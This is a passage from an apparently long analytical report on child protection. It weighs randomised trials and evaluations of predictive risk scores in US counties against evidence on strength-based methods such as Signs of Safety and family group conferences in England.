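If the mother refused all help and the child kept arriving hungry, the school would have to decide again whether to refer the family. A supporter of the social model could accept a visit from a social worker, preferably one who could spend money on the family. An abolitionist would look to relatives and neighbours instead. The child might then depend on the grandmother, who could offer breakfast and a bed but would have no legal power to keep the child if the mother objected.

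## Do risk scores keep children safer?

A score that ranks families well may still not help children. Workers deciding whether to visit a home may ignore the score, use it to pick families they would have visited anyway, or make a visit that does not help. The best test is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which cases come with a score and researchers compare what happens to the children. Researchers have run such trials in three American counties. Two report benefits, which came about in different ways, and the third had too little statistical power to show whether children were safer.

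### Fewer hospital visits in Colorado

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial that followed 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and was listed by August 2020 in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for trials.

Three or four teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday morning to go through new referrals. They hear the caller's account, look up the family's records and decide together whether to investigate. They investigate about 30 per cent of cases. During the trial, the software showed the team a score from 1 to 20 for some households, chosen at random, and no score for the rest. Children who were referred again stayed in the same group. Like Allegheny's, the score used past records to predict whether a child would be removed from home, but it did not include the new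 allegation. Workers could look up nearly all the same records themselves, whether or not they saw a score.

Teams did not have to open or follow the score. They mentioned it in their notes for at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit that other research has linked with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the referral to leave out medical checks that an investigation might prompt. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

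| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.543 | −13 per cent | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21 per cent | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12 per cent | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44 per cent | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34 per cent | 0.14 |
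| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16 per cent | 0.59 |

All six measures fell, but none of the changes was statistically significant on its own. An index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. Other methods gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.10.

The best-known result is a fall in injury visits, from about 17 per 100 children to 13. Earlier versions of the paper reported a fall of 29 per cent. The current estimate is 21 per cent, with a wide margin of error that runs from a fall of 43 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent. The score also seems to have helped the children who were worst off, as the share with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5 per cent to 0.6 per cent. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Grimon and Mills had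 not planned to test it.

Two checks make the findings more credible. The total number of hospital visits did not fall significantly, so families were probably not just avoiding hospitals. A technical problem also kept the team from seeing scores for 11 per cent of the children who should have had one, and the results for those children were similar to those of the group without scores.

### The same number of investigations

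The teams with scores did not investigate more families or investigate high-scoring families more often. This is surprising if the score is meant to work by directing investigators to the highest-scoring families. Grimon and Mills offer two reasons. First, the new allegation often determines whether the law allows or requires a visit, whatever the family's history. Second, another visit might have added little for many high-scoring families because the agency already knew them well. In the previous year, it had investigated 30 per cent of the children with the top score.

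They argue that the teams instead became better at choosing among families with similar scores. When the team had seen a score, investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent when it had not. The investigators did not receive the score. Children screened out by teams with a score also had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits later, which suggests that these teams were leaving out fewer children in danger. The difference in hospital visits falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

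The improvement was concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the team recorded uncertainty in its notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider the present concern. The developers of the Allegheny tool had hoped for this effect.

To reduce injuries by 21 per cent, a risk score would have to greatly improve how teams choose which families to visit. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 children would be injured without a visit, and that a visit halves a child's risk of injury. Teams that visited 30 per cent of families at random would reach 30 of these children and prevent 15 injuries, leaving 85. To cut that by 21 per cent, to 67, teams with a score would have to reach 66 of the children with the same number of visits. Repeat referrals gave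 the teams more than one chance to reach a child, but the true effect is probably still smaller than 21 per cent.

Deciding by the score alone was neither legal nor practical, so Grimon and Mills simulated it from the trial data instead of testing it. They concluded that workers with a score probably did better than the score alone would have. If they are right, an agency that required its workers to investigate every high-scoring family could lose some of the benefit.

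### More services and removals in Northampton

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a score at a later stage, when supervisors of child protection investigations decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months and gave supervisors a score alongside the usual case records.

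With the score in use, more of the children at the highest predicted risk received services or entered foster care, and little changed for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened.

The two trials therefore suggest that scores can help in different ways. In Colorado, teams used a phone call and some records to decide which families to visit, and the score seems to have improved their discussion without making them prioritise high-scoring families. In Northampton, supervisors decided how much to do in cases already under investigation, and they did more for the families with the highest scores. An agency cannot assume that a score that helped at one stage will help at the other.

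The fall in later referrals in Northampton is encouraging but hard to interpret. Services may have made some homes safer, but a child in foster care is also less likely to be named in a new report about the parents, because the child no longer lives with them. If much of the fall came from removals, whether it was good for those children depends on how much danger they were in and how much the separation hurt them.

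In the invented case, a Northampton supervisor would see the score when a worker might already have met the mother and grandmother. A high score might bring the family help with food sooner, but it might also make the supervisor less willing to rely on the grandmother.

Research elsewhere on scores at this stage has produced mixed results. The sociologist Martin Eiermann studied 121 American counties and found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments (cited in Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*).

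### How workers respond to a score

The third trial tested a tool developed by the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand. The trial began in Douglas County, Colorado, in February 2019 and was meant to last a year, according to the centre's *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published the results in 2025. Teams with a score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases and treated low-risk ones much the same.

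The trial could not show whether children were safer. It randomly assigned teams instead of families, so a family that came back might have a score one time and not the next, which made the groups harder to compare. The pandemic further disrupted the trial.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 recorded team meetings covering 207 referrals. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral. They first reviewed the records and the caller's report and reached a view, and only then opened the score if they had one.

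When the score supported the team's decision, the workers said so and moved on without questioning the score. Scores in the middle of the range meant little to them. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another described such scores as useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were likely to enter foster care, but the workers discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

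When the score differed from their own judgment, the workers usually explained it away. They said it gave too much weight to the past or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, and missed the context. In one case, they doubted the tool could take into account that the parents had been sober for two weeks. In another, they thought the score reflected old allegations against a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight. They screened out one child with a score of 19 partly because nothing in the report suggested he was malnourished.

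Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, the team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse because important details were missing. A score of 16 led one worker to reconsider the child's cuts, which might or might not have come from scratching. In the second, which concerned sexual abuse, a score of 20 prompted the team to contact colleagues who were already handling another referral about the child. Across all referrals, scores were not significantly associated with screening decisions.

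The workers' objections were often reasonable, since the model left out the current report. But workers were sometimes mistaken about how the model worked. Some assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, which it did not. Training lasted three hours, and some workers admitted they had not read the materials. The recordings come from the tool's early days in one county, and workers may have behaved differently because they knew researchers would study them.

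The timing of the score may help explain why it had so little influence. In the larger Colorado trial, a worker consulted the score after the team had heard the caller's account, and the team then discussed the case until everyone agreed. In Douglas County, the team had already decided when the score arrived. People who have just given their reasons for a decision may well prefer to defend it. Neither trial tested the effect of timing, but an agency could do so cheaply.

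Because of a technical limitation, an agency in a large county in the western United States could display risk scores only in morning meetings. Haim and Vaithianathan compared mornings with afternoons before and after the tool arrived, using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each for one person on one referral. With scores, teams screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the remaining cases down a less intrusive track. They did not change their decisions on high-risk referrals, and the effects faded over time.

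Similar scores have led to slightly more investigations of high-risk families in one county, fewer of low-risk families in another, and neither change in a third. How a team works seems to matter at least as much as the score's accuracy.

### Custody, siblings and what has changed

The Colorado trial offers some evidence against the complaint, made by supporters of strength-based assessment, that risk scores direct attention to a family's past. Grimon and Mills searched the teams' notes for words about family structure, such as "sibling", "custody" and "co-parenting", and for words about time, such as "new", "prior", "immediate" and "sober". When a score was available, the share of cases with at least one word about family structure rose by 4.1 percentage points, or 7 per cent, and the share with at least one word about time rose by 4.3 points, or 6.5 per cent.

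They interpret this as a shift towards information the score could not supply. The team could see that a family had a history, so it asked who was looking after the children now and what was different this time. A worker drawing up a Signs of Safety map would ask much the same questions. In the invented case, a score that included the old referral might lead the team to ask whether anything had changed since. If the caller knew that the mother had left her partner, or that the grandmother collected the child, the team would then be more likely to discuss those facts.

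The evidence for this is weak. The increases were small, and the one for family structure was not quite statistically significant. The words are also ambiguous. "New" might describe a new job or a new violent boyfriend, and the list of words about time includes "past" and "history", which a team might write only because seeing the score reminded it of the family's record. None of the words refers directly to a strength. A team could mention the child's siblings and custody arrangements without asking who keeps the child safe.

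Even if the interpretation is correct, the score itself may not have been necessary. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that some of the benefit could have come from a general reminder of the family's history, whatever the score. A printed card with the questions "Who lives with the child now?" and "What has changed since the last referral?" might have had a similar effect. The trial did not include a group that used such a card, so it cannot show whether a score works better.

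### Allegheny County before and after

Allegheny County introduced its tool for all eligible referrals at once, so evaluators could only compare the periods before and after. The county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the tool under a competitive contract. The county's Department of Human Services acknowledges in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that their method is less robust than a randomised trial.

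In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) studied about 31,000 children referred before the county introduced the tool and 34,000 referred afterward. They included only referrals the county was free to screen out. They counted a decision to screen in as accurate if the county then took further action, such as opening a case, or if someone referred the child again within 60 days. They counted a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody referred the child again within 60 days.

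| Percentage of children, before → after | All | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 48.2 → 46.2 | 43.7 → 42.9 | 53.1 → 50.3 |
| Accurate, among those screened in | 42.9 → 46.6 | 39.3 → 46.4 | 47.3 → 47.5 |
| Accurate, among those screened out | 85.0 → 84.3 | 84.1 → 83.8 | 84.4 → 83.0 |

The tool and its accompanying policies led to about 24 additional accurate decisions a month to screen in, after adjustment for changes in the mix of cases. This improvement partly faded, and the accuracy of decisions to screen out may have fallen slightly.

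Calling this measure "accurate" overstates what it shows. The county's own staff decide whether to take further action, so the measure partly reflects whether investigators agreed with screeners. If the county investigated a child, took no further action and received another referral a month later, the first decision still counted as accurate. Other changes also took place at the same time. For example, screeners gained a larger role in the decision, and the county stopped requiring a home visit before it screened out a child aged four to six.

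The evaluation also tested whether scores make workers more consistent. Among 11 screeners who handled many referrals in both periods, differences in decisions did not shrink significantly, but the sample was too small to rule out an improvement.

The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), examined the version of the tool that uses LASSO. It again used 2015 and 2016 as the comparison, but the new period began more than three years later, in October 2019, and included the start of the pandemic. To allow for other changes, the evaluation also looked at referrals for abuse, which the county must investigate whatever the score.

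Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 33 per cent, among the referrals for which screeners used the score, and by 1.5 points, also 33 per cent, among abuse referrals. Much of the fall probably had some other cause, such as new policies or the pandemic.

There is better evidence for an effect on new referrals. New referrals fell by 4.4 per cent among children the county had investigated and by 5.4 per cent among those it had screened out, but they did not fall significantly after abuse referrals. However, school closures may have affected reports of neglect and abuse differently. Investigated children also became 3.8 percentage points more likely to need a second investigation within 180 days. The evaluators take this as a sign that screeners were finding children with real problems, but it also suggests that the first investigation had often not solved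 them.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince conclude that the tool and the policies around it brought modest improvements, but they cannot separate the effects of the two. Neither evaluation measured deaths or near-deaths, so neither supports the 23 per cent fall that Safe and Stable Futures credits to predictive models. That paper also claims a 20 per cent fall in new referrals, but the falls the evaluations found were much smaller.

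### Differences between groups of children

Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), the press release on the first evaluation, credited the tool with reducing racial disparities. Some of the reduction came from a change in accurate decisions to screen in, as the table above shows. Before the tool, these were 8 percentage points more common for Black children than for white children. Afterwards, the difference was about 1 point, because the rate had risen for white children and barely changed for Black children. But the evaluators found no large or consistent differences between racial groups in the tool's effects.

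In the second evaluation, removals within 180 days of an investigation fell from 8.7 to 5.0 per cent for Black children and from 7.3 to 5.9 per cent for white children. Some other gaps widened. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is a more detailed study of Allegheny that also covers these gaps.

The Colorado findings are more hopeful but very imprecise. Without the score, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children had more worrying hospital visits than other children. With the score, these gaps were 50 to 80 per cent smaller, but Grimon and Mills could not rule out chance as the explanation. Earlier versions of their paper had reported a highly significant result because of a software error.

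The trial also found that teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. Teams with the score investigated the two groups at similar rates. If this is right, a low score protected some Black families from unnecessary visits. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. Such a large effect needs confirmation in a county with a larger Black population.

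### Injuries, referrals and removals as measures of safety

The studies agree less than they seem to, partly because they measure safety in different ways. The clearest example is removal, where more removals of high-risk children count in Northampton as a sign that help went where it was needed, while fewer removals count in Allegheny as a sign of safety. Both readings could be right, but a removal rate alone cannot show whether the right children went into care. In the Colorado trial, only 2 per cent of the children entered foster care, so the trial could have missed even a fairly large effect.

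New referrals depend on who sees the child and decides to call. The Colorado trial found no significant change in new referrals, even though hospital visits linked with maltreatment fell. Police referrals, which investigators confirm more often, fell by 12.5 per cent and school referrals rose by 7.6 per cent, but either change could be due to chance. A parent who loses trust in services and avoids them may also have fewer referrals, even if the child is no safer.

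Hospital records are the strongest of the three because child protection staff do not create them. They still include broken arms from football and asthma attacks that better housing might have prevented. More seriously, they miss most neglect. If the child in the invented family went hungry for a year and fell behind at school, the hospital might have no record of it. The Colorado results are therefore good evidence about injury and acute danger, but much weaker evidence about the problems that bring most families to an agency.

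### Researchers' ties to the developers

Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the tools used in Allegheny, Douglas County and the Colorado trial, co-wrote two of the studies above. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who also helped develop the Allegheny tool, co-wrote one. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool they tested, but their trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. Vaithianathan's centre supplied the scores and the record of which group each household was assigned to.

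These ties are a reason to want independent trials, but not to dismiss the results. Random assignment, a public plan and hospital data from outside the agency all limit how much a sympathetic researcher can skew the results. Grimon and Mills have also published corrections that made their findings less impressive. But they made some important choices after the trial began. For example, the current version of their paper leaves out 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where workers did not use the tool.

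The Douglas County researchers did not help develop that tool, and the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) describes their evaluation as independent. They found the smallest effects on workers' decisions, but their trial was the least able to detect a benefit.

### What the scores were compared with

The usefulness of these results for an agency depends on what it does now.

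| Study | Decision | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Screening | The same teams, with records but no score |
| Baron and colleagues | Scrutiny of investigations | Standard case records without a score |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Screening | Teams without a score |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Screening | Afternoon meetings without a score |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Screening | Earlier years with no structured tool |

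Risk scores are always compared with ordinary practice, which was already fairly good in Colorado because several people discussed each referral with the family's records in front of them. A county where one screener decides alone might gain more from a score, but it might gain just as much from team meetings.

None of these studies compares a score with a strength-based method, and there seems to be no trial that does. They cannot show that Colorado's children did better than they would have if the teams had trained in Signs of Safety. They also do not show that an agency must choose between a score and a strength-based method.

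Structuring an assessment may not be enough to make children safer. The Safeguarding Children Assessment and Analysis Framework (SAAF) guides social workers through gathering information, analysing the harm to a child and planning what to do, but leaves the judgement to them. Geraldine Macdonald and colleagues compared it with usual practice in a randomised trial in England, and reported to the Department for Education in 2017 that they had found no evidence of better outcomes for children. Yet structured judgement of this kind had the highest predictive accuracy in the meta-analysis by Zhu and colleagues. Even a method of the most accurate type can fail to make children safer if workers do not use it fully, or if they have little help to offer after the assessment.

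A more useful trial would split screening teams into three groups. One would receive a score, another would answer a few set questions about who protects the child and what has changed, and the third would work as usual. Researchers could then track the children's injuries, school attendance and time in care, and ask the families whether the agency's visit had helped.

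## Do strength-based methods keep children safe and at home?

Few studies comparing strength-based methods with ordinary practice use a measure as independent as the hospital records in Colorado. Most count the children who enter care or the families who come back to the agency. The best evidence is for family group conferences and comes from a large English trial. There is much less evidence for Signs of Safety, although about two thirds of English councils use it in some form.

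### Signs of Safety in ten English councils

In *Signs of Safety*, Sheehan, O'Donnell and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on whether the method of that name safely reduces the number of children in care. They found few studies, and none good enough to answer the question. They stressed that this lack of evidence does not show that the method fails or that it has no other benefits. Some research suggested that it helped workers engage parents, children and relatives. But nobody had clearly defined good Signs of Safety practice, so an evaluator could not easily tell whether a family had received it.

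A larger body of data came from councils that the Department for Education paid to adopt the method. Foundations' *Signs of Safety evaluation* describes a comparison between nine of these councils and similar ones that did not use it. The analysts used records on individual children and compared how outcomes changed over time in each group, much as researchers did with Flint and other Michigan cities. They asked four things:

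- how long assessments took;
- how often a family was referred again after the council had decided to take no further action;
- how often a new referral led to a child protection plan or to care;
- how often children in care lived with relatives or friends, which is known as kinship care.

They found no moderate or strong evidence of improvement on any of these. The one clear difference was that children in care were less likely to be in kinship care where councils used Signs of Safety, which is awkward for an approach that relies on relatives to keep children safe. The number of children in care did not fall. The councils in the programme had fewer children in care than similar councils, but the gap did not change over time, according to Community Care's *‘Little evidence’ Signs of Safety improves practice or children’s outcomes*. The number should have fallen if kinship care was less common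 only because relatives were stepping in early enough to keep children out of care, so that those who did enter had fewer relatives able to take them.

The comparison was part of a wider evaluation that King's College London published in January 2021. Its lead researcher, Baginsky, describes the fieldwork in *Signs of Safety*. Researchers went with social workers on visits to families in two councils that used the method and two that used other approaches. They saw no difference in how the social workers practised. Parents' scores on two questionnaires, about their engagement and their working relationship with the social worker, did not differ significantly either. Relationships were better where the social worker was more competent in general, whichever approach the council used.

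The evaluators also found no sign that the method had improved staff wellbeing or kept more social workers in their jobs. They concluded there was "little evidence" that it led to better practice or reduced the risk to children. Michael Sanders, who took part in the research and ran the What Works Centre for Children's Social Care, told Community Care that councils already using Signs of Safety could probably continue safely, but that others should think again before starting.

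Most of the detailed evidence came from five councils, and the observations from only four, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But it is evidence against the large improvements that supporters had predicted. Sheehan and colleagues quote Andrew Turnell, one of the method's founders, as saying in 2017 that introducing it across Ireland would make children safer and reduce the number in care.

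### Was the method at fault, or the councils?

Munro, Turnell & Murphy (MTM), the consultancy that helped the councils adopt Signs of Safety, replied that none of them had fully adopted it. In its view, the studies show how hard the method is to introduce, not what it does for families who receive it.

Good evidence supports the first part of this reply. Baginsky found that councils used the method inconsistently. Some social workers treated it as a set of values, others as an assessment form, and others as boxes to tick to get through the computer system. Researchers on home visits often could not tell whether a social worker was using it.

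If partial use explains the disappointing results, fuller use should produce better ones. The evaluators tested this and found that case files showing more detailed use of the method did not contain more thorough assessments, and that social workers who used it more did not have significantly better relationships with parents. These findings are not decisive, because even the social workers who used the method most may have fallen short of what the developers intended. But the developers need some evidence that families do better when social workers apply the method well, and these checks did not provide any.

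MTM argues that each council's results depended on its leadership and on how far it changed its own systems to fit the method. During the project, Ofsted, the English inspectorate, raised some of the councils to "outstanding" and lowered others to "inadequate". However, a council with good managers and a stable workforce is likely both to introduce any new method more successfully and to impress inspectors, so the inspection results cannot show what Signs of Safety contributed.

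The reply is also of little help to a council deciding whether to adopt the method. The councils in the programme had government money and up to three and a half years of support from the developers' consultancy, which few other councils could expect. MTM itself warned that introducing the method badly could make things worse.

### Munro's argument against trials

Eileen Munro raises a more fundamental objection in *Causality and its implications for Theories of Change* (2020), where she argues that a randomised trial is the wrong way to evaluate a reform that changes how a whole organisation works. Munro is an emeritus professor at the London School of Economics and a former government adviser on child protection. She is also a partner in MTM, so she has a stake in the answer.

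Her argument relies on the philosopher John Mackie's account of causes. Many causes produce an effect only in combination with other things, and other combinations can produce the same effect. Suppose the child in the invented family starts eating breakfast every day. The worker's questions about what was already going well may have led to this, but only because a grandmother nearby was willing to cook. Without her, the same questions would not have worked, and in another family a school breakfast club might have solved the problem without them. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

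Munro also applies this to organisations. Heavy workloads weaken the effect of Signs of Safety because workers have too little time with each family, and a new director who dislikes the method can end it. A trial reports only the average result across families who made great progress, families who made none and families who got worse, and a council cannot tell from that average which conditions made the difference.

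This is a good reason to collect more information than trials usually do, but not to avoid trials. A trial does not require that a method always work or work alone. Random assignment should give both groups about the same mixture of helpful grandmothers and overloaded workers, so the trial shows whether adding the method improves results on average. Munro's own claim is that Signs of Safety "tends to be helpful", and an average can reveal such a tendency.

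Randomised trials are also hard to run in practice. If a council has to change its forms, supervision and management, it cannot easily offer the new system to half its families and the old one to the rest. Researchers would have to randomise whole councils or offices, and they would need many of them. The New Hampshire study of trauma-informed practice had only ten offices, and its results were hard to interpret.

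Baginsky, who has no such stake, also thinks a trial would be premature, because social workers do not yet use the method consistently enough. She recommends a larger version of her comparison between councils, with researchers observing the work. In *Just because we can does not mean we should*, Holmes, Hood and colleagues (2026) warn about studies that rely only on agencies' records, which do not show what workers did with a family and may omit the reasons why one council differs from another. They cite an Australian study in which the numbers of children in care and substantiated reports both rose after the agency introduced Signs of Safety. The method might have caused the rise, or the agency might have adopted it because pressure was already growing.

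Munro and her colleagues have developed ways to measure how much of the method a family receives and how well workers deliver it. She suggests that researchers use these measures to compare families who receive the complete service with those who receive part of it or none. The comparison would be useful, but workers may find it easier to deliver the complete service to cooperative families, who would probably have done better anyway. Assigning families at random is the most reliable way to prevent this problem.

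### The trial of family group conferences

A family group conference is easier to test because a council can offer one to some families without changing everything else. Taylor, Blackshaw and colleagues (2023) report the first British trial, which was also the largest anywhere, in *Randomised controlled trial of family group conferencing at pre-proceedings stage*. They work for Coram, a children's charity that does not run conferences.

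The trial concerned families close to losing their children, at what is called the pre-proceedings stage. At this stage, an English council is considering an application to court and normally sends the parents a letter setting out its concerns and what they must change. Twenty-one councils randomly assigned these families, between September 2020 and May 2022, to either the usual services alone or the usual services plus a referral for a conference. The main analysis covers 2,548 children in 1,471 families, though the number with usable data was smaller for every outcome.

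| Outcome | Referred | Not referred | Children with data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In care after 6 months | 33.1 per cent | 41.8 per cent | 2,209 | 0.003 |
| In care after 12 months | 36.2 per cent | 44.8 per cent | 1,227 | 0.03 |
| In care after 18 months | 36.2 per cent | 47.5 per cent | 312 | 0.12 |
| Council began court proceedings | 59.2 per cent | 71.7 per cent | 1,251 | Below 0.001 |
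| Average days in care over 12 months | 87 | 115 | 1,433 | 0.06 |

The researchers had chosen the 12-month result in advance as the most important. The difference of 8.6 percentage points means that about one fewer child was in care for every 12 whose families the council referred. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 0.95, where 1 would mean no effect, so the true reduction could be much larger than 8.6 points or close to zero.

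At the start, 34 per cent of the children in the group without a referral had a mother who had already had a child removed, compared with 28 per cent in the referred group. The 12-month figures in the table are adjusted for this difference. When the researchers also adjusted for other differences, including whether the child was already on a protection plan, the reduction in the risk of being in care shrank from 19 to 14 per cent.

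*Impact of Family Group Conference referrals at pre-proceedings stage on child outcomes* (Dorsett, 2024), the journal article on the trial, also reports that referred children spent less time in care, an unadjusted average of 87 days against 115. After adjustment, the 28-day difference falls to 19 days and is no longer statistically significant. The original report's summary mistakenly gives 87 and 115 days as results for the first six months, when the difference was only about ten days.

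The effect after 18 months was about as large as before, but it was not statistically significant. Taylor and colleagues think this is because only 312 children had entered the trial early enough to have data. They may be right, but the trial cannot show that the benefit lasts.

### How a conference could make so much difference

Fewer than half of the families in the referred group had a conference. Some families declined, and social workers never passed on the names of others. The researchers still compared everyone in the two groups, because families who accept a conference probably differ from those who refuse.

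About 50 per cent of children in the referred group had a family conference, compared with 4 per cent in the other group. If the conferences alone caused the 8.6-point difference, they must have lowered the chance of being in care by roughly 18 points for the children whose families held one. That is a more impressive result, but perhaps harder to believe, because it is a large effect for a meeting of about three hours, even with weeks of preparation. The researchers interviewed relatives and social workers from four families who had conferences, and none of them thought the conference had made a major difference.

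Part of the effect may have come from council staff, who decided whether to go to court and knew which families had a referral. Some councils said that staff were more likely to delay court proceedings so that a conference could take place. A delay would reduce the number of children in care after six or 12 months even if the same children entered later. Social workers may also have thought better of parents who took part. But the coordinators often described relatives who offered help that the social worker had not known about, which is how the method is supposed to work.

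Because of the pandemic, only 40 per cent of the conferences took place entirely in person. Daybreak, the charity that trained the staff, did not consider an online meeting a true family group conference, partly because someone off camera could be pressuring a relative to keep quiet. In-person conferences might therefore work better than the trial suggests. The usual services were also sometimes similar to the conferences, since 13 of the 21 councils offered some other kind of family meeting.

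Each conference cost £8,911 on average, including the cost of setting up the services. Taylor and colleagues estimate that councils still saved £960 per child in the first year because foster and residential care are expensive.

### The objection to choosing families at random

In 2019, before the trial began, 14 academics wrote an open letter arguing that leaving the offer of a conference to chance was unethical, because every family should be entitled to one. The What Works Centre replied that no family in the trial would have had a referral without it. Community Care reported that Robin Sen, who had signed the letter, still objected after the results came out. Sen considered the design contrary to the social work principles of participation and self-determination.

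Some practitioners shared these doubts. Family judges in two areas were reluctant to accept random selection. Two councils said they were sending more families for conferences at an earlier stage, which the trial did not cover, so that families would not miss out through random selection.

The What Works Centre responds well to the complaint that families lost something. None of the 21 councils had been offering conferences at this stage, all the families kept the usual services, and no one knew whether a conference would help. The Productivity Institute (2026), a British research organisation, defends the trial on similar grounds and argues that the long-term benefit justified the short-term ethical difficulty.

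The reply does not answer the claim that relatives are entitled to take part in decisions about a child. If they are, councils should offer conferences whether or not fewer children enter care, and no trial is needed to justify them. Isabelle Trowler, the government's chief social worker for children and families, said of the trial: "Nothing makes the Treasury sit up like an RCT." Governments usually need such evidence because they have to choose between conferences and other uses of the money.

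English councils must now normally offer a family meeting before applying for a care order, so researchers cannot repeat the trial in the same form. They could still test whether an independent coordinator and private family time, which the law leaves optional, make a difference.

### Conferences in other studies

Earlier research was much less favourable. *Family Group Conference Provision in UK Local Authorities* (Wood, Scourfield and colleagues, 2024) cites three international reviews with mixed findings, and a Dutch randomised trial in which conferences led to more placements away from home than the usual service. Differences in the conferences' quality and timing, and in the families involved, may explain some of the disagreement. The English result applies to families on the edge of court proceedings and may not hold for families at an earlier stage.

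Wood and colleagues also examined 34 English councils in the two years before and after they introduced conferences. The number of children in care rose from 74.4 to 82.7 per 10,000, and most of the increase was in foster care with relatives or friends, which rose from 17.5 to 23.4. This is not evidence that conferences put more children in care, because more children were entering care than leaving it in both periods, so the total would probably have grown anyway. The increase in kinship care is more encouraging, since conferences are meant to find relatives who can look after a child when the parents cannot, but it could also reflect a national trend.

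In a more recent study, *How Do Family Group Conference Outcomes Vary By Implementation Context*, Liao, Scourfield and colleagues (2026) surveyed 380 members of 155 families shortly before a conference, then two weeks and six months afterwards. Children's quality of life had improved after two weeks, especially in families who felt they had taken a full part. By six months the improvement had levelled off. Families who had experienced domestic abuse reported little change at first and more change later. The study had no comparison group, so some families might have improved without a conference, particularly as councils tend to arrange one when things are at their worst.

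Nobody has yet reported how the children in the English trial fared in later years. Foundations' *Listening to families* notes that England has had no national system for tracking what happens to families after a conference. Researchers at Cardiff University and elsewhere are carrying out another evaluation, which will use council records as well as families' own reports.

### Assessment instead of investigation

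Some US agencies apply a similar idea much earlier. Under differential response, they investigate the more serious reports and give lower-risk families the alternative response, an assessment that does not lead to a finding on whether abuse or neglect occurred. Critics fear that workers will miss abuse if they do not investigate.

In *Differential Response in Child Welfare*, Keo used 15.7 million reports from 2004 to 2019 to test the effect of differential response. States introduced the policy in different years, so Keo could compare changes in states that had just adopted it with changes elsewhere. On average, it did not make children more likely to be reported again within three years.

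This policy is meant to spare families an investigation without leaving children worse off, so a finding of no difference is favourable. The randomised experiment in the Chapin Hall review had even better results. However, a national average can hide states where children did worse, and new reports are an imperfect sign of harm, as in the trials of risk scores.

Differential response also depends on judging risk, since the agency has to decide which families are suitable. The invented family might well qualify based on what the school reported. If a worker learned of the violent former partner during the assessment, they would need to be able to move the family to an investigation.

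### Does looking for strengths make workers too hopeful?

Some social workers worry that looking for strengths encourages false optimism. One, commenting on Community Care's report, said that Signs of Safety relied too heavily on strengths and made it harder to talk honestly with families about risk. Another, with 15 years in child protection, replied that a worker can focus on strengths and still talk honestly about risk.

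The charge is plausible because a family's strengths are often easy to find and pleasant to discuss. A worker who writes "loving mother" and "supportive grandmother" may feel reassured, although neither entry shows that the child is safe from the former partner. Parents who want the agency to leave also have a reason to supply such details.

Supporters reply that the method guards against this with its rule that only demonstrated protection counts as existing safety. In Turnell and Murphy's 2013 case, a long list of strengths was not enough to keep the children at home. A worker who followed this rule would be harder to reassure than one who relied on a general impression of the parents.

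The rule protects children only if workers apply it, and an overloaded worker could fill in the form without doing so. According to Holmes and colleagues, research on Signs of Safety has found that social workers adopt its forms more easily than its underlying way of working. Requiring demonstrated protection is one of the harder parts, because the worker has to question an encouraging story and may disappoint a parent who has begun to trust her.

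If false optimism were common and serious, councils that used the method should have closed more cases too early, and more of those families should have been referred again. The nine-council comparison tracked new referrals after a decision to take no further action, and whether they led to a protection plan or care. Sanders said the research had not found "very substantial harms". This is some reassurance about ordinary cases but very little about deaths, which are so rare that a comparison of nine councils could not detect even a large increase.

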